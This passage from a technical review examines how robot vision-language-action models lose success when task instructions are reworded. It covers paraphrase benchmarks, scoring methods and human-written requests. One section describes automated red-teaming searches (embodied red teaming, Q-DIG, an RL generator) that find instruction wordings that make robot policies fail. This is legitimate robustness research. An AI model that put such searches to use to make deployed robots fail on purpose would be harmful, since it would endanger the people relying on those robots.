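The ten tasks probably contribute as well. Seven of the ten instructions use the word "put", so it is mostly the nouns that distinguish the tasks, and a policy that failed to recognise a new verb would lose little information. If the tasks were lifting, tilting, shaking and emptying the same bowl, the verb would matter most, and the result might well be reversed. The overall scores also depend on the mix of paraphrases. About 52% of them rename an object, and a benchmark with a smaller share of these would have reported smaller drops for the same robots.

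The instructions in the large robot datasets used for pretraining are less varied than the datasets' size suggests. In *Let's Talk About Language! Investigating Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues converted the instructions in several datasets into vectors and counted how many independent directions were needed to capture 95% of the variation. With one standard encoder, the count was 27 for RT-1, a dataset of kitchen tasks, and 115 for Bridge, compared with 393 for GLUE, a collection of general language tests. The only words that appeared in all the robot datasets were "move", "close", "open" and "pick". Bridge is a partial exception to this lack of variety, with entries such as "brinjal" for an eggplant.

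### More tasks and a frozen backbone

Two of the comparisons in the table test possible remedies. One compares a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on the ten Goal tasks with a version trained on all forty tasks from the four main suites. The drop was almost the same, at 33.2 points with ten tasks and 32.4 with forty. The forty-task version handled renamed objects slightly worse.

Kim and colleagues conclude that greater task diversity does not improve robustness to wording, but the evidence supports a narrower claim, because the model learned only one wording for each of the thirty added requests. Training on hundreds of tasks might still help if their instructions used different names for the same things.

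Fine-tuning on a few dozen sentences might damage what π0.5's backbone had learned about language, so the other comparison includes a version with the backbone frozen and only the action expert trained. When the wording changed, this version kept only half of its original success rate, while the ordinary version kept almost three quarters.

This is a poor test of whether fine-tuning damages the backbone, because the frozen version failed in 21% of rollouts even with the original wording. Those failures suggest that the action expert could not use the backbone's unadapted output well. The backbone may still have interpreted "cooker" correctly. Kim and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on limited data degrades the backbone's knowledge, but that joint training is necessary for the robot to work.

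### Where the failed attempts go

A robot that fails after hearing a paraphrase may have misunderstood the task, or it may have understood and then fumbled. Kim and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing the path of the arm in failed and successful rollouts. They did this for each model and each of the ten tasks:

1. Record the position of the gripper in three dimensions throughout every rollout, leaving out its orientation and whether it is open.
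2. Take the successful rollouts, reduce each path to 50 points, and average them point by point. This gives a reference path.
3. Cut every rollout to at most the length of the longest successful one, reduce it to 50 points, and measure its distance from the reference path.
4. Set the threshold at the largest distance found among the successful rollouts. A failure within the threshold counts as an error of execution, and a failure beyond it counts as an error of planning.

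The distance in step 3 is the dynamic time warping distance, which allows for two arms following the same route at different speeds. Comparing the tenth point of one path with the tenth point of the other would penalise a robot for being slow. Dynamic time warping instead matches the points in order but lets one point match several. If p₁ to p₅₀ and q₁ to q₅₀ are the two paths, the smallest total distance up to points i and j is

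D(i, j) = |pᵢ − qⱼ| + the smallest of D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1) and D(i − 1, j − 1).

D(50, 50) is the distance between the whole paths, and Kim and colleagues divide this distance by the paths' length. An average path makes sense as a reference here because LIBERO's demonstrations of a Goal task and the successful rollouts all follow nearly the same route.

Across configurations, the share of failures beyond the threshold ranged from 79.5% for π0.5 with the frozen backbone to 95.5% for OpenVLA-OFT trained on Goal. The threshold is generous because a single unusual success can raise it, but stricter thresholds only increased the share of failures that counted as planning errors.

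The result is consistent with a new wording making the robot attempt the wrong task, but the method can't fully establish this, because an arm that knocks the bowl over and spends the remaining time chasing it also ends up far from the reference path. The frozen version of π0.5 failed in 21% of rollouts with the original wording, where unfamiliar wording couldn't have been the cause, yet only 12.5% of its rollouts on the paraphrases were counted as execution errors. Some execution errors on the paraphrases were therefore probably counted as planning errors.

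A better check would identify the task the robot carried out instead. Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal (2026) could do this in *CoBoVLA* because their model converts each instruction into a short code that shows which task it has chosen before it plans any movement. For 181 of the 4,092 paraphrases, the model chose the code of another Goal task. None of those rollouts succeeded, and in 175 of them the robot carried out the other task. When paraphrases of the instruction to put the bowl on top of the cabinet used "sideboard" instead of "cabinet", the model chose "put the bowl on the plate" for 32 of 34.

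CoBoVLA succeeded in 91.0% of rollouts with the correct code, almost the same as with the original instructions, and in 27.2% with any other code. Misread instructions accounted for about 60% of its failures on paraphrases. This is good evidence that wording can lead a robot to perform the wrong task competently. It doesn't prove that the same thing happens in π0.5 or OpenVLA-OFT, which have no such code to choose and might produce a movement that belongs to no task.

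### Later scores, and the best so far

Wang, Rao and colleagues (September 2026) ran six released models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* on the standard LIBERO suites, on LIBERO-Para and on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that also changes the scene. Four were VLAs. The other two, FastWAM and Cosmos Policy, were world-action models, which also use what a network has learned from video about how scenes change. Each figure is a success rate (%) averaged over three complete runs. The last column averages the results for changes to the camera, robot, lighting, background, image noise and layout.

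| Model | Standard suites | LIBERO-Para | LIBERO-Plus, reworded | LIBERO-Plus, other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.9 | 82.2 | 91.1 | 78.8 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.1 | 75.7 | 89.0 | 73.9 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9 | 74.3 | 83.9 | 75.1 |
| π0.5 | 96.5 | 71.3 | 86.0 | 85.3 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.6 | 70.5 | 89.1 | 80.5 |
| FastWAM | 96.6 | 51.2 | 67.0 | 70.7 |

The models' scores differ by at most 1.6 points on the standard suites but by as much as 31 points on LIBERO-Para. Handling scene changes well does not necessarily mean handling paraphrases well. Of the six models, π0.5 ranked first on scene changes but fourth on paraphrases, while UnifoLM-VLA-0 ranked first on paraphrases and third on scene changes. The rank correlation between the two was 0.09, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With only six models, this estimate is very uncertain, but it gives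 no reason to use one kind of robustness as a proxy for the other.

As of early December 2026, the highest published LIBERO-Para score is 82.24%, achieved by UnifoLM-VLA-0, an 8.9-billion-parameter model from the robot maker Unitree. Wang and colleagues tested it without any training on paraphrases. They label the result a near-reproduction and exclude it from their strict comparisons, in which GR00T-N1.7 scored highest at 74.3%.

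CoBoVLA reached 81.1% in November with only about 250 million parameters. Arora and colleagues present this as the record, but their table of earlier results omits UnifoLM-VLA-0. They also ran each paraphrase only once, and they trained the part of the model that processes instructions on about 27,000 other machine-written paraphrases. They removed exact matches with LIBERO-Para, but many near matches must remain, so the test wordings were less new to CoBoVLA than to UnifoLM-VLA-0. The two scores are too close, and the conditions too different, to say which model is more robust. Among models trained only on the original wordings of the Goal tasks, Yin and Zhang's best result was 75.8%, for a modified π0.5.

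Scores from different papers can also be hard to compare because copies of LIBERO differ in their instructions. Arora and colleagues noticed that some copies take the instruction from a different part of the task file, where five of the ten Goal tasks are worded slightly differently (for example, "open the middle layer of the drawer"). On those five tasks, SmolVLA succeeded in 37 of 50 rollouts with the usual wording and 11 of 50 with the alternative. A research group that unknowingly used such a copy would report the result of a paraphrase test as the model's standard score.

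High scores on LIBERO-Para may also be easier to get than its 4,092 sentences suggest, because they cover only ten tasks. A program could match each paraphrase to the nearest of the ten original instructions and pass that instruction to an ordinary policy. It might score very well but would be useless for any task outside those ten. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is possible but have not tried it.

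### Why the drop depends on the benchmark

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) at first seemed to contradict all of this. It applied seven kinds of change to the four main LIBERO suites and tested ten models. Some of the rewritten instructions added irrelevant chat to the task, and others replaced an object's name with a common-sense description of it. Rewording caused the second-smallest average drop of the seven, 25.3 points, and OpenVLA-OFT lost only 15.6. The 2025 abstract called the models "largely insensitive to language variations", but the abstract of the version published at a computer-vision conference in 2026 does not include that claim.

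The choice of suites probably explains much of the contradiction. LIBERO-Plus includes the three suites in which a model can usually infer the task from the layout. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as usual on one of them, Object, when Fei and colleagues gave it a blank instruction.

During training on those suites, the picture alone was enough to predict the movement, so training did little to teach the policy what the words meant. Rewording an instruction then does no harm at test time, because the policy wasn't relying on the words. In one experiment, *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". π0.5 still succeeded in 56.2% of rollouts on Object but only 10.8% on Goal, about what it would get by choosing one of the ten tasks at random.

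A small drop can therefore mean that a policy can follow instructions worded in many ways or that it ignores the instructions. An average over the four suites mixes these two cases in proportions that depend on each suite's share of the instructions. The Goal suite accounts for 410 of the 1,537 reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus (27%) and all of those in LIBERO-Para.

This probably also explains much of the disagreement that Wang and colleagues found between the two benchmarks. Their six models averaged 84% on the reworded instructions of LIBERO-Plus and 71% on LIBERO-Para, and the two rankings correlated only moderately (0.60). Cosmos Policy came second on LIBERO-Plus, practically level with Xiaomi-Robotics-0, but fifth on LIBERO-Para, as one would expect of a model that relies heavily on the scene.

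Some policies do not infer the task from the scene, even when the scene makes it clear. The original OpenVLA lost 49.7 points on the reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus, far more than OpenVLA-OFT. Wanna and colleagues found something similar in 2025 with a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on the ten tasks of the Long suite. They had GPT-4o write paraphrases that avoided the verbs, objects and sentence patterns most common in the dataset. For example, "Put both the cream cheese box and the butter in the basket" became "In the basket, place both the cream cheese and the butter". The average success rate fell from 66% to 32%. In a paired test across the ten tasks, the probability of a difference that large arising by chance was about 1 in 5,000.

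Wanna and colleagues attribute the drop to minor shifts in syntax, but their example also replaces "put" with "place" and drops the word "box", so the experiment can't show how much of the drop is due to word order. The experiment was also designed to find difficult wordings, whereas LIBERO-Para spreads its paraphrases fairly evenly over 43 types. The two drops would therefore measure different things even if the models were the same.

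OpenVLA's lower scores show that unfamiliar wording can disrupt a policy even when the instruction isn't needed to identify the task. In training, every picture came with a familiar sentence, so the network was never trained to act when the wording was unfamiliar. Training on more varied sentences seems to reduce this effect. In *CoTinyVLA* (2026), removing paraphrases from the training data of a model with under a billion parameters lowered its score on LIBERO-Plus's reworded instructions by 12.3 points but did not affect its scores on the benchmark's six other kinds of change.

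Another defect in LIBERO-Plus affects the comparison between changes in wording and visual changes. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) reports that 8,493 of the benchmark's 10,030 test cases have stray text at the end of the instruction, listing settings used to generate the case, such as the camera position or noise level. The reworded instructions don't have this text. Cases meant to test a new camera angle or a darker room therefore often altered the instruction too, and some of the drop in performance that Fei and colleagues attribute to the camera may have come from the stray text.

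## Searches for the best and worst wording, and wording from people

Benchmarks such as LIBERO-Para sample many kinds of paraphrase and report an average. Some researchers instead generate many wordings, test each one on the robot, and keep those that work best or worst. This shows how far wording alone can move the success rate, but estimating how often a user would happen to choose a bad wording requires a sample of what people actually say.

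Picking the best and worst wordings by their measured success rates also tends to exaggerate the difference between them. Suppose a robot's true success rate is 50% with each of 48 wordings, and researchers try each wording 36 times. By luck alone, the best wording will appear to succeed about 68% of the time and the worst about 32%, a difference of 36 points where none exists. Researchers can correct for this by testing the chosen wordings again, preferably from new starting layouts.

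### Automated searches for failing instructions

Automated searches of this kind began with Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Here the attacker is GPT-4o, which receives a picture of the scene and a short task label such as "turn_off_light". The search then runs in rounds:

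1. GPT-4o writes five sets of instructions that should describe the task correctly but be hard for the robot.
2. A program keeps the set whose instructions differ most from one another.
3. The robot attempts every instruction in that set in simulation.
4. The instructions that failed go into GPT-4o's prompt as examples for the next round.

The goal is to choose N feasible instructions c₁ to c_N that minimise

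R(c₁) + … + R(c_N) − Div(c₁, …, c_N),

where R is the robot's success rate with an instruction and Div measures the variety of the set. Without the second term, the search could settle on one failing sentence and many near copies of it.

Karnik and colleagues mainly tested 3D Diffuser Actor, a policy with about 200 million parameters. On CALVIN, it succeeded about 90% of the time with the benchmark's own instructions, 67% when GPT-4o simply rephrased them, and 53% with instructions from the search. In the search, GPT-4o tried to write difficult instructions, at first without any feedback about failures. This first batch lowered 3D Diffuser Actor's success rate from 79% to 3% on RLBench, another simulated benchmark, and OpenVLA's success rate at picking up a Coke can from 76% to 31%. On CALVIN, GPT-4o also received feedback, which lowered success further. Instructions refined against 3D Diffuser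 Actor also caused many failures in a second policy, GR-1, so the two models share some weaknesses.

This procedure doesn't check that an instruction still describes the task. GPT-4o is only instructed to keep it correct, and a search for instructions that make the robot fail will also favour incorrect ones. At least two of the worst wordings that Karnik and colleagues list look like mistakes. For pushing a block into the drawer, the worst was "Start by identifying the drawer and open it fully", which doesn't mention pushing anything. For turning off the light bulb, it was to "reach the button and press it", but in CALVIN a switch controls the bulb and the button controls a separate light. A robot that followed either instruction would have failed the test. Other wordings on the list are fair, such as "Grab the crimson cube and raise it", with which the robot succeeded 58% of the time.

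Automatic checks may not solve this. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) had a language model screen paraphrases of LIBERO instructions for changes of meaning. One of the researchers then read 240 that had passed and judged that 78 of them (32%) changed the task. When these were left out, the average drop in performance from paraphrasing stayed within its original margin of error, so the faulty paraphrases had not distorted the average much. They could distort a list of worst cases far more, because a search for the worst wording picks the paraphrases with the lowest performance, and faulty ones are likely to be among them.

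Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*, designed a search called Q-DIG that gives less reward to faulty instructions. If p is the robot's success rate with an instruction, the instruction scores p(1 − p). The score is highest (0.25) when the robot succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. An instruction for the wrong task usually scores zero because the robot fails every time. But a valid instruction also scores low if the robot always or almost always fails. "Switch on the hot plate", with its 2% success rate, would score only 0.02. Q-DIG keeps the highest-scoring wording in each of eight styles, including slang, rare vocabulary and step-by-step instructions.

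Srikanth and colleagues compared sampled and searched wordings on the same policies, using LIBERO's Goal suite. The figures are success rates (%). The last three columns each use two wordings per task, with 50 rollouts per wording.

| Model | Original wording | Simple rephrasing | Embodied red teaming | Q-DIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.4 | 90.3 | 66.2 | 63.9 |
| π0.5 | 96.8 | 90.7 | 62.3 | 67.5 |
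| GR00T N1.6 | 77.0 | 28.2 | 18.1 | 33.7 |

OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 lost 6 or 7 points with simple rephrasing and 29 to 35 with wordings found by search, so testing only simple rephrasings would have missed most of the drop. GR00T N1.6 lost 49 points with simple rephrasing, so its weakness could be found without a search.

Wordings found by search can sound natural. Forty people ranked examples from the three methods by how human they sounded, and Q-DIG's came first with an average rank of 1.67, ahead of simple rephrasing (2.10) and embodied red teaming (2.24). The failures can also occur on real robots. A real arm successfully pushed a Coke can in 9 of 10 attempts with the original wording, 0 of 10 with one Q-DIG wording and 10 of 10 with another. In simulation, there were 4 successes in 10 attempts with the first Q-DIG wording and 10 in 10 with the second.

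The lowest scores come from *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming* (Tong, He and colleagues, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to train a generator to write varied instructions that make a policy fail. Its instructions reduced average success for π0 and OpenVLA from 93.3% to 5.9%, so these models evidently fail on a wide variety of instructions. But a generator trained to find failures will keep producing them even if people hardly ever talk that way, so the 5.9% doesn't estimate performance in a kitchen.

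### Changing one word at a time

Watts and Cui searched for much smaller changes. They define a single-edit swing as a pair of instructions for the same outcome that differ by one edit but have significantly different success rates. They tested π0 on SIMPLER's Bridge tasks and π0.5 on LIBERO. Their version of π0 had already been trained on rephrased instructions, which should have made it less sensitive to wording.

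A language model read the results of earlier trials and proposed sets of wordings that might produce different results. Watts and Cui then ran each wording 72 times on π0 or 50 times on π0.5. They kept a set if the difference between its best and worst wording was significant at the 5% level and, for π0.5, was also at least 18 percentage points. The table shows some of the effects, in percentage points.

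| Edit | Model | Change in success |
|---|---|---|
| "plate" becomes "dish" | π0 | −19 |
| "plate" becomes "dish" | π0.5 | −56 |
| "soda" becomes "pepsi" | π0 | +39 |
| "Pepsi" becomes "pepsi" | π0 | +44 |
| "purple" added to "eggplant", one task | π0 | +61 |
| "purple" added to "eggplant", another task | π0 | −30 |
| "black" added to "keyboard" | π0 | +42 |
| "yellow" added to "plate" | π0 | −22 |
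| "black" added to "bowl" | π0.5 | −20 |

The specific everyday name of an object usually worked better than a general word such as "drink" or "thing", even if the name never appeared in the robot's training data. The effect of colour words is harder to predict. With π0, a colour tended to help when the noun was missing from the training language and to hurt when the noun was familiar, but in the two eggplant results the same word helped in one task and hurt in the other. Someone giving instructions would struggle to guess these effects. On one LIBERO task, π0.5 succeeded every time with "fire up the stove" but only 6% of the time with the more ordinary "turn on the stove".

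Some of the differences are probably due to chance. Watts and Cui tested 426 pairs of wordings on π0.5 without correcting for the number of tests, and about 21 would be significant at the 5% level even if wording had no effect. A strict correction divides the 5% threshold by 426. With 50 rollouts per wording, a 40-point difference would still be significant, but a 20-point difference would not. The 56-point loss from "dish" is therefore unlikely to be luck, while the 20-point loss from "black bowl" could be. The 19-point loss from "dish" on π0 is less certain by itself, but it is more believable because the same edit also hurt π0.5. Ambiguity also produced false results, and Watts and Cui discarded eight of the 23 significant sets for π0.5 because of it.

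Chance matters most in the comparison of familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Among tasks used in fine-tuning, 44% of the pairs showed a significant swing of at least 18 points, compared with only 5% among other tasks. A test at the 5% level would produce about that smaller share even if wording made no difference, though the 18-point requirement should lower the chance rate somewhat, so a few of those swings may be real. Chance can't explain the 44%, but that figure isn't the share of all one-word edits that matter, because the language model had chosen pairs that looked promising.

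Watts and Cui infer that success on fine-tuned tasks depends on memorised wordings. A separate comparison of whole sets of wordings on 28 LIBERO tasks supports this. On fine-tuned tasks, π0.5 succeeded 97% of the time with the canonical instruction and 47% with deliberately convoluted wording. On the other tasks, the figures were 52% and 48%. The lower success rate on the other tasks doesn't fully explain their smaller drop, since 52% could still have fallen much further. But the 52% may be an average of some tasks that the robot nearly always completes and others that it never does, and wording would have little effect on either.

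### The best wording a search can find

Watts and Cui also searched for the wording that works best. They call this an oracle search because it uses information that a user wouldn't have, namely the results of trying every candidate on the task. For π0, they used 12 tasks and 24 starting layouts:

1. A vision-language model writes 16 rephrasings of the task.
2. The robot tries each one 36 times, twice from each of 18 layouts.
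3. The vision-language model sees all the scores so far and writes 16 more. There are three rounds, which gives 48 candidates.
4. The candidate with the highest success rate wins.
5. The robot tries the winner 12 more times from each of the 24 layouts, six of which played no part in the selection.

The improvement over the canonical instruction is the task's headroom, or

headroom = success with the best wording − success with the canonical instruction.

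The fifth step guards against selecting a wording that scored well by chance. The gain was the same on the six new layouts alone, so the selection did not cause it.

Five of the 12 tasks were familiar and seven unfamiliar. The two groups' success rates differed by 21 points before the search and by 3 points with the best wording for each task. Watts and Cui conclude that much of what looks like a failure to generalise is a problem of phrasing.

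A robot can score low on unfamiliar tasks because of how the instructions are worded, even if it can recognise the objects and make the movements. π0 did considerably better on those tasks when a different sentence described them, with the same weights, objects and layouts. It must already have been able to perform the movements in the additional successful rollouts, but the standard wording often failed to trigger them. Two policies that both score 30% on unfamiliar tasks could therefore need different remedies. If one reaches 50% with better wording, more practice at grasping may not be what it needs most.

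The way Watts and Cui grouped the tasks makes the result less surprising. They judged familiarity only by the nouns in the canonical instruction, so the groups differed in their words by definition. Replacing an unfamiliar noun with a better one removes part of that difference. The groups are also small, with five tasks in one and seven in the other, so another selection of tasks could have produced a quite different gap.

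Their own results for π0.5 on LIBERO are less dramatic. They group tasks by whether they were part of fine-tuning, regardless of the nouns used. The best wording raised success from 97% to 99% on fine-tuned tasks and from 52% to 66% on the others, which narrowed the gap from 45 points to 33. The 14-point gain is notable because ordinary and convoluted rephrasings had made almost no difference to those tasks. A policy can perform about the same across a sample of paraphrases and still do better with a few rare ones.

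An oracle score measures what a policy can do under ideal instructions. It takes many rollouts to obtain, with 1,728 for each π0 task before the final measurement. Presenting the score as the success rate a user could expect would be misleading, but comparing it with the ordinary score helps show whether a robot lacks a skill or has the skill and fails to connect it with the request.

### How people phrase requests

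To find out what users might say, Watts and Cui surveyed 37 acquaintances aged 11 to 85. They watched a video of a robot completing each task and wrote how they would ask an eight-year-old, an adult and a robot to do it. They never saw the canonical instruction. The survey produced 392 phrases, 363 of them unique, and Watts and Cui kept the spelling mistakes. They then tested the phrases on the 12 π0 tasks, alongside two sets written by a vision-language model, one meant to sound natural and the other to be convoluted.

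| Wording | Phrases | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 12 | 36.1 |
| Natural, machine-written | 186 | 26.0 |
| Convoluted, machine-written | 72 | 24.5 |
| From people | 363 | 23.0 |

π0 succeeded no more often with ordinary people's wording than with wording designed to be awkward. Its success rate was 13 points lower than with the canonical instructions, a drop of more than a third. The canonical figure is uncertain because each task has only one canonical phrase. The other three figures are close enough that their order may be due to chance, and they give little reason to worry that machine-written paraphrases exaggerate the problem. This version of π0 had also been trained on rephrased instructions to help it with exactly this kind of request, but much of its sensitivity to wording remained. However, the respondents were the researchers' acquaintances, and most of the phrases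 were addressed to a child or an adult. People may well speak differently to a robot, especially once they've learned what it understands.

For *Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa* (2026), a student workshop paper at the computational-linguistics conference EACL, Moskalenko, Pugacheva and colleagues had five crowd workers rewrite each instruction, and experts removed rewrites that changed the meaning. They used the remaining rewrites to test OpenVLA, π0 and a smaller model, UniAct, on LIBERO's four main suites, and MoDE only on the Long suite. They also tested LLARP, a model that controls a simulated household robot, in a different simulator.

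The reported typical loss is nearly 20%. The average over the 14 combinations of model and task set is 18 percentage points, but the models differ greatly. On the four LIBERO suites, π0 lost an average of 10 points, OpenVLA 17 and UniAct 31. UniAct's success rate on the Object suite fell by almost half, from 86.5% to 44.6%, although the layout in that suite usually identifies the task. Each LIBERO figure comes from 150 rollouts, so it is uncertain by up to eight points either way.

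The crowd workers could see the original sentence, which probably kept their versions close to it. For example, one worker changed "put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet" to "move the bottle of wine to the top of the cabinet". People who have only watched a video have no sentence to imitate, so collecting rewrites is likely to underestimate the effect of spontaneous speech.

Moskalenko and colleagues also gave the language model DeepSeek V3 much the same rewriting task. In the 13 combinations with both kinds of paraphrase, success averaged 62% with human paraphrases and 64% with DeepSeek's. Together with the survey by Watts and Cui, this suggests that machine paraphrases are a reasonable stand-in for human ones on average. They can still be misleading for a particular system, such as LLARP, which succeeded 97% of the time with DeepSeek's wording and 84% with people's wording, which described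 locations and actions in more varied ways.

People also say things that have nothing to do with the task. Moskalenko and colleagues added irrelevant remarks of seven to ten words before or after the command, and π0's success rate on Goal fell from 91.5% to 44.8%. In one rollout with a remark of this length, the command was "turn on the stove", but the arm picked up a cup. Shorter remarks lowered success more when they resembled the training commands, for example by stating where another object was. The test is somewhat artificial because the LIBERO versions run the remark and the command together without punctuation, as in "nostalgia strikes after dinner put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet", which a person might need to read twice to understand.

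Longer tasks add another difficulty because people leave more unsaid. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed 50 people demonstrations of 15 tasks and asked how they would instruct another person. Instructions averaged 9.1 words for tasks that required a single manipulation and 15.8 words for tasks that required three or more. People spelled out the manipulation in the single-manipulation tasks, but their instructions for the longer tasks included only 21% as many separate manipulations as the tasks required. For example, a person might ask for all the yellow objects to go in one bin and leave the listener to work out which objects those were.

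Xu and Wu then generated instructions that left out different kinds of information and tested them on π0.5 in 120 simulated tasks. It succeeded 38.0% of the time when the instructions spelled everything out. The success rate was 2.8 points lower when the robot had to resolve references from the scene, such as "the bin on the left", 4.5 points lower when the instructions described the desired result instead of the action, and 15.2 points lower when they stated only a general intention. Part of that last drop may be due to ambiguous instructions. "I want the objects sorted by color" does not specify which colour goes in which bin, so a robot could do as the speaker asked and still fail the test.

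These habits are nearly the opposite of what embodied red teaming tends to find. Many of its worst wordings contain too much detail, such as "Check for obstructions, then apply force to close the drawer snugly", which succeeded 1% of the time, whereas Xu and Wu's participants became less explicit as the tasks grew. A developer who fixed only the failures found by red teaming could end up with a robot that handles overly detailed instructions but still can't follow a short request to tidy up.

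## How success is counted over a set of paraphrases

A test with many wordings produces a success or failure for every combination of task, wording and starting layout. Researchers reduce thousands of these results to one or two numbers, and the method they choose can determine which robot looks more robust. Suppose robots A and B each attempt four tasks, with four wordings per task. Robot A fails with every wording of one task and succeeds at everything else. Robot B fails with one wording of each task. Both succeed in 12 of 16 attempts, but a user can rely on any of the four wordings for three tasks with robot A and for none with robot B.

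### Averages over rollouts and over tasks

The most common score is the mean over all rollouts, which Kim and colleagues use for their main LIBERO-Para results. It counts success with any wording equally, so it can't distinguish robot A from robot B, which both score 75%. It also gives more weight to tasks with more wordings. If one task has 900 wordings with a 90% success rate and another has 100 with a 30% success rate, the mean over rollouts is 84%. Averaging within each task first, and then over the two tasks, gives 60%.

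On LIBERO-Para, averaging over tasks gives nearly the same success rate as averaging over all rollouts, because every task has between 386 and 423 paraphrases. CoBoVLA, for example, averages 81.2% over the ten tasks and 81.1% over all rollouts. Li and colleagues run the same number of rollouts for every task in a suite, so the two averages are identical. The choice of average matters more for wordings collected from people, who may offer many for one task and few for another. Watts and Cui average the rollouts for each phrase and then average over phrases, so a phrase counts once even if several people wrote it. Counting it once per person instead changed their success rates by less than a percentage point.

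Either average can hide large differences between tasks. CoBoVLA succeeded on 98.6% of the paraphrases of "turn on the stove", but on only 64.4% of those for opening the top drawer and putting the bowl inside. Arora and colleagues report the figures for all ten tasks in one small table.

### The worst wording, and success with every wording

A stricter score takes the lowest success rate among the wordings of each task and averages those rates over tasks. Robot A still gets 75%, but robot B gets 0%. This score suits settings where one misunderstood request could do damage. It leaves out the other wordings, so a robot that fails with one wording in a hundred scores the same as one that fails with all of them.

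The red-teaming studies by Karnik, Srikanth and their colleagues come closest to this measure, since they report average success with wordings that a search selected for causing failures. Researchers can't test every possible wording, and the lowest score tends to fall as they try more, so a worst-case score is hard to interpret without knowing how many wordings were tested. For example, if a robot fails with 10% of all wordings, a random sample of three will include a failing one 27% of the time, and a sample of thirty will 96% of the time.

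A related measure is the share of tasks that the robot completes with every wording. This is close to what users want, which is to ask for a task without remembering a special phrase. But a single failure disqualifies a task, even if the cause was a slipped grasp. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time with each of 400 wordings has less than a 2% chance of succeeding with all of them. CoBoVLA would score 0% on LIBERO-Para by this measure because it failed at least once on all ten tasks, including in 6 of 414 rollouts of the stove task. The measure is not among LIBERO-Para's official scores. A more practical version might use ten or twenty wordings per task, run each several times, and require a success rate of at least 80% with every one.

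### The drop from the canonical instruction

Many papers report how much success falls when the wording changes. The fall can be in percentage points or relative to the original success rate:

drop in points = canonical success − paraphrase success

relative drop = drop in points ÷ canonical success

Kim, Arora and their colleagues report drops in percentage points, as do Yin and Zhang. *From Intention to Execution* (2025), a study of how well VLAs generalise, gives both point and relative drops. In one of its tests with a reworded action, a fine-tuned π0 fell from 36% to 11%, a drop of 25 points, or 69% in relative terms. In the same test, the small model Octo fell from about 1% to zero, a drop of only about one point but a relative drop of 100%.

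Papers don't always make clear whether a drop in success is in percentage points or relative to the original rate. *Colosseum V2* (2026), a benchmark for one-armed and two-armed robots, reports that paraphrasing lowered π0.5's success rate on the two-armed tasks by 24.0%, and elsewhere gives the relative change as 63.6%. The two figures would agree if the 24.0% were in percentage points and the original success rate were about 38%.

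The drop in success under paraphrase makes policies that ignore the instruction look robust. In *Colosseum V2*, this probably explains why the older imitation-learning policy ACT lost only 0.28% on one-armed tasks and 0.57% on two-armed ones. To allow for this, Li and colleagues also divide the drop by the success lost when the robot is given another task's instruction. For the original OpenVLA on the Spatial suite, paraphrasing lowered success by 38 points and giving another task's instruction lowered it by 83, so the paraphrase removed 46% of what the instruction contributed.

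The drop also depends on the success rate on the original instructions, so it can grow when a policy improves. Yin and Zhang modified π0.5 and reduced its drop from 19.4 to 15.4 points. Half of that reduction came from better performance on paraphrases and half from worse performance on the original instructions. After twice as much training, the modified model did better than the unmodified one on both sets of instructions, yet its drop was 20.2 points. Comparing only the drops would lead readers to pick the wrong model, and publishing both success rates avoids this.

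### PRIDE, a score weighted by distance

Kim and colleagues object to counting all paraphrases equally, because a policy can reach a respectable average by succeeding only on the easy ones. They propose PRIDE (Paraphrase Robustness Index in Robotic Instructional DEviation), which gives more credit for succeeding on wordings that are further from the original. The calculation has four steps.

1. **Keyword similarity.** Take the content words of the original, o₁ to oₙ, and of the paraphrase, p₁ to pₘ. A language model converts each word w into a vector e(w). Match each original word to the most similar word in the paraphrase, using the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and average the results: S_K = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(e(oᵢ), e(pⱼ)).
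2. **Structural similarity.** Parse both sentences into trees that show which word depends on which. The nodes carry grammatical labels instead of the words themselves. The tree edit distance, TED, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one tree into the other. With |T_O| and |T_P| as the numbers of nodes, S_T = 1 − TED ÷ (|T_O| + |T_P|).
3. **Distance.** Combine the two similarities: PD = 1 − (αS_K + (1 − α)S_T). The default for α is 0.5, which weights them equally.
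4. **Score.** Let y be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Then PRIDE = 100 · Σ(y · PD) ÷ Σ PD, summed over all rollouts.

The division in the last step gives a score of 100 to a policy that always succeeds. Without the division, that policy would score only the average distance of the paraphrases.

Kim and colleagues give the distances for three paraphrases of "turn on the stove". The last column below is the average success rate (%) across all seven configurations on paraphrases of the same type.

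| Paraphrase | Keyword distance (1 − S_K) | Structural distance (1 − S_T) | PD | Success for this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "carefully turn on the stove" | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 90.8 |
| "turn on the range" | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 71.8 |
| "Is the range hot yet?" | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 33.2 |

Adding "carefully" leaves every keyword in place and inserts one node. The trees have four and five nodes, so the structural distance is 1 ÷ 9, or 0.11. The structural distance for "turn on the range" is 0.38, which corresponds to three edits in two four-word sentences, even though replacing one noun with another shouldn't change the grammar. The parser probably read "on the range" as the place where the turning happens, so some of what PRIDE counts as structure is parsing error.

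The effect of the weights can be shown with four paraphrases, whose distances of 0.05, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.55 add up to 1.20. Two policies each succeed on three of the four, so both have a success rate of 75%.

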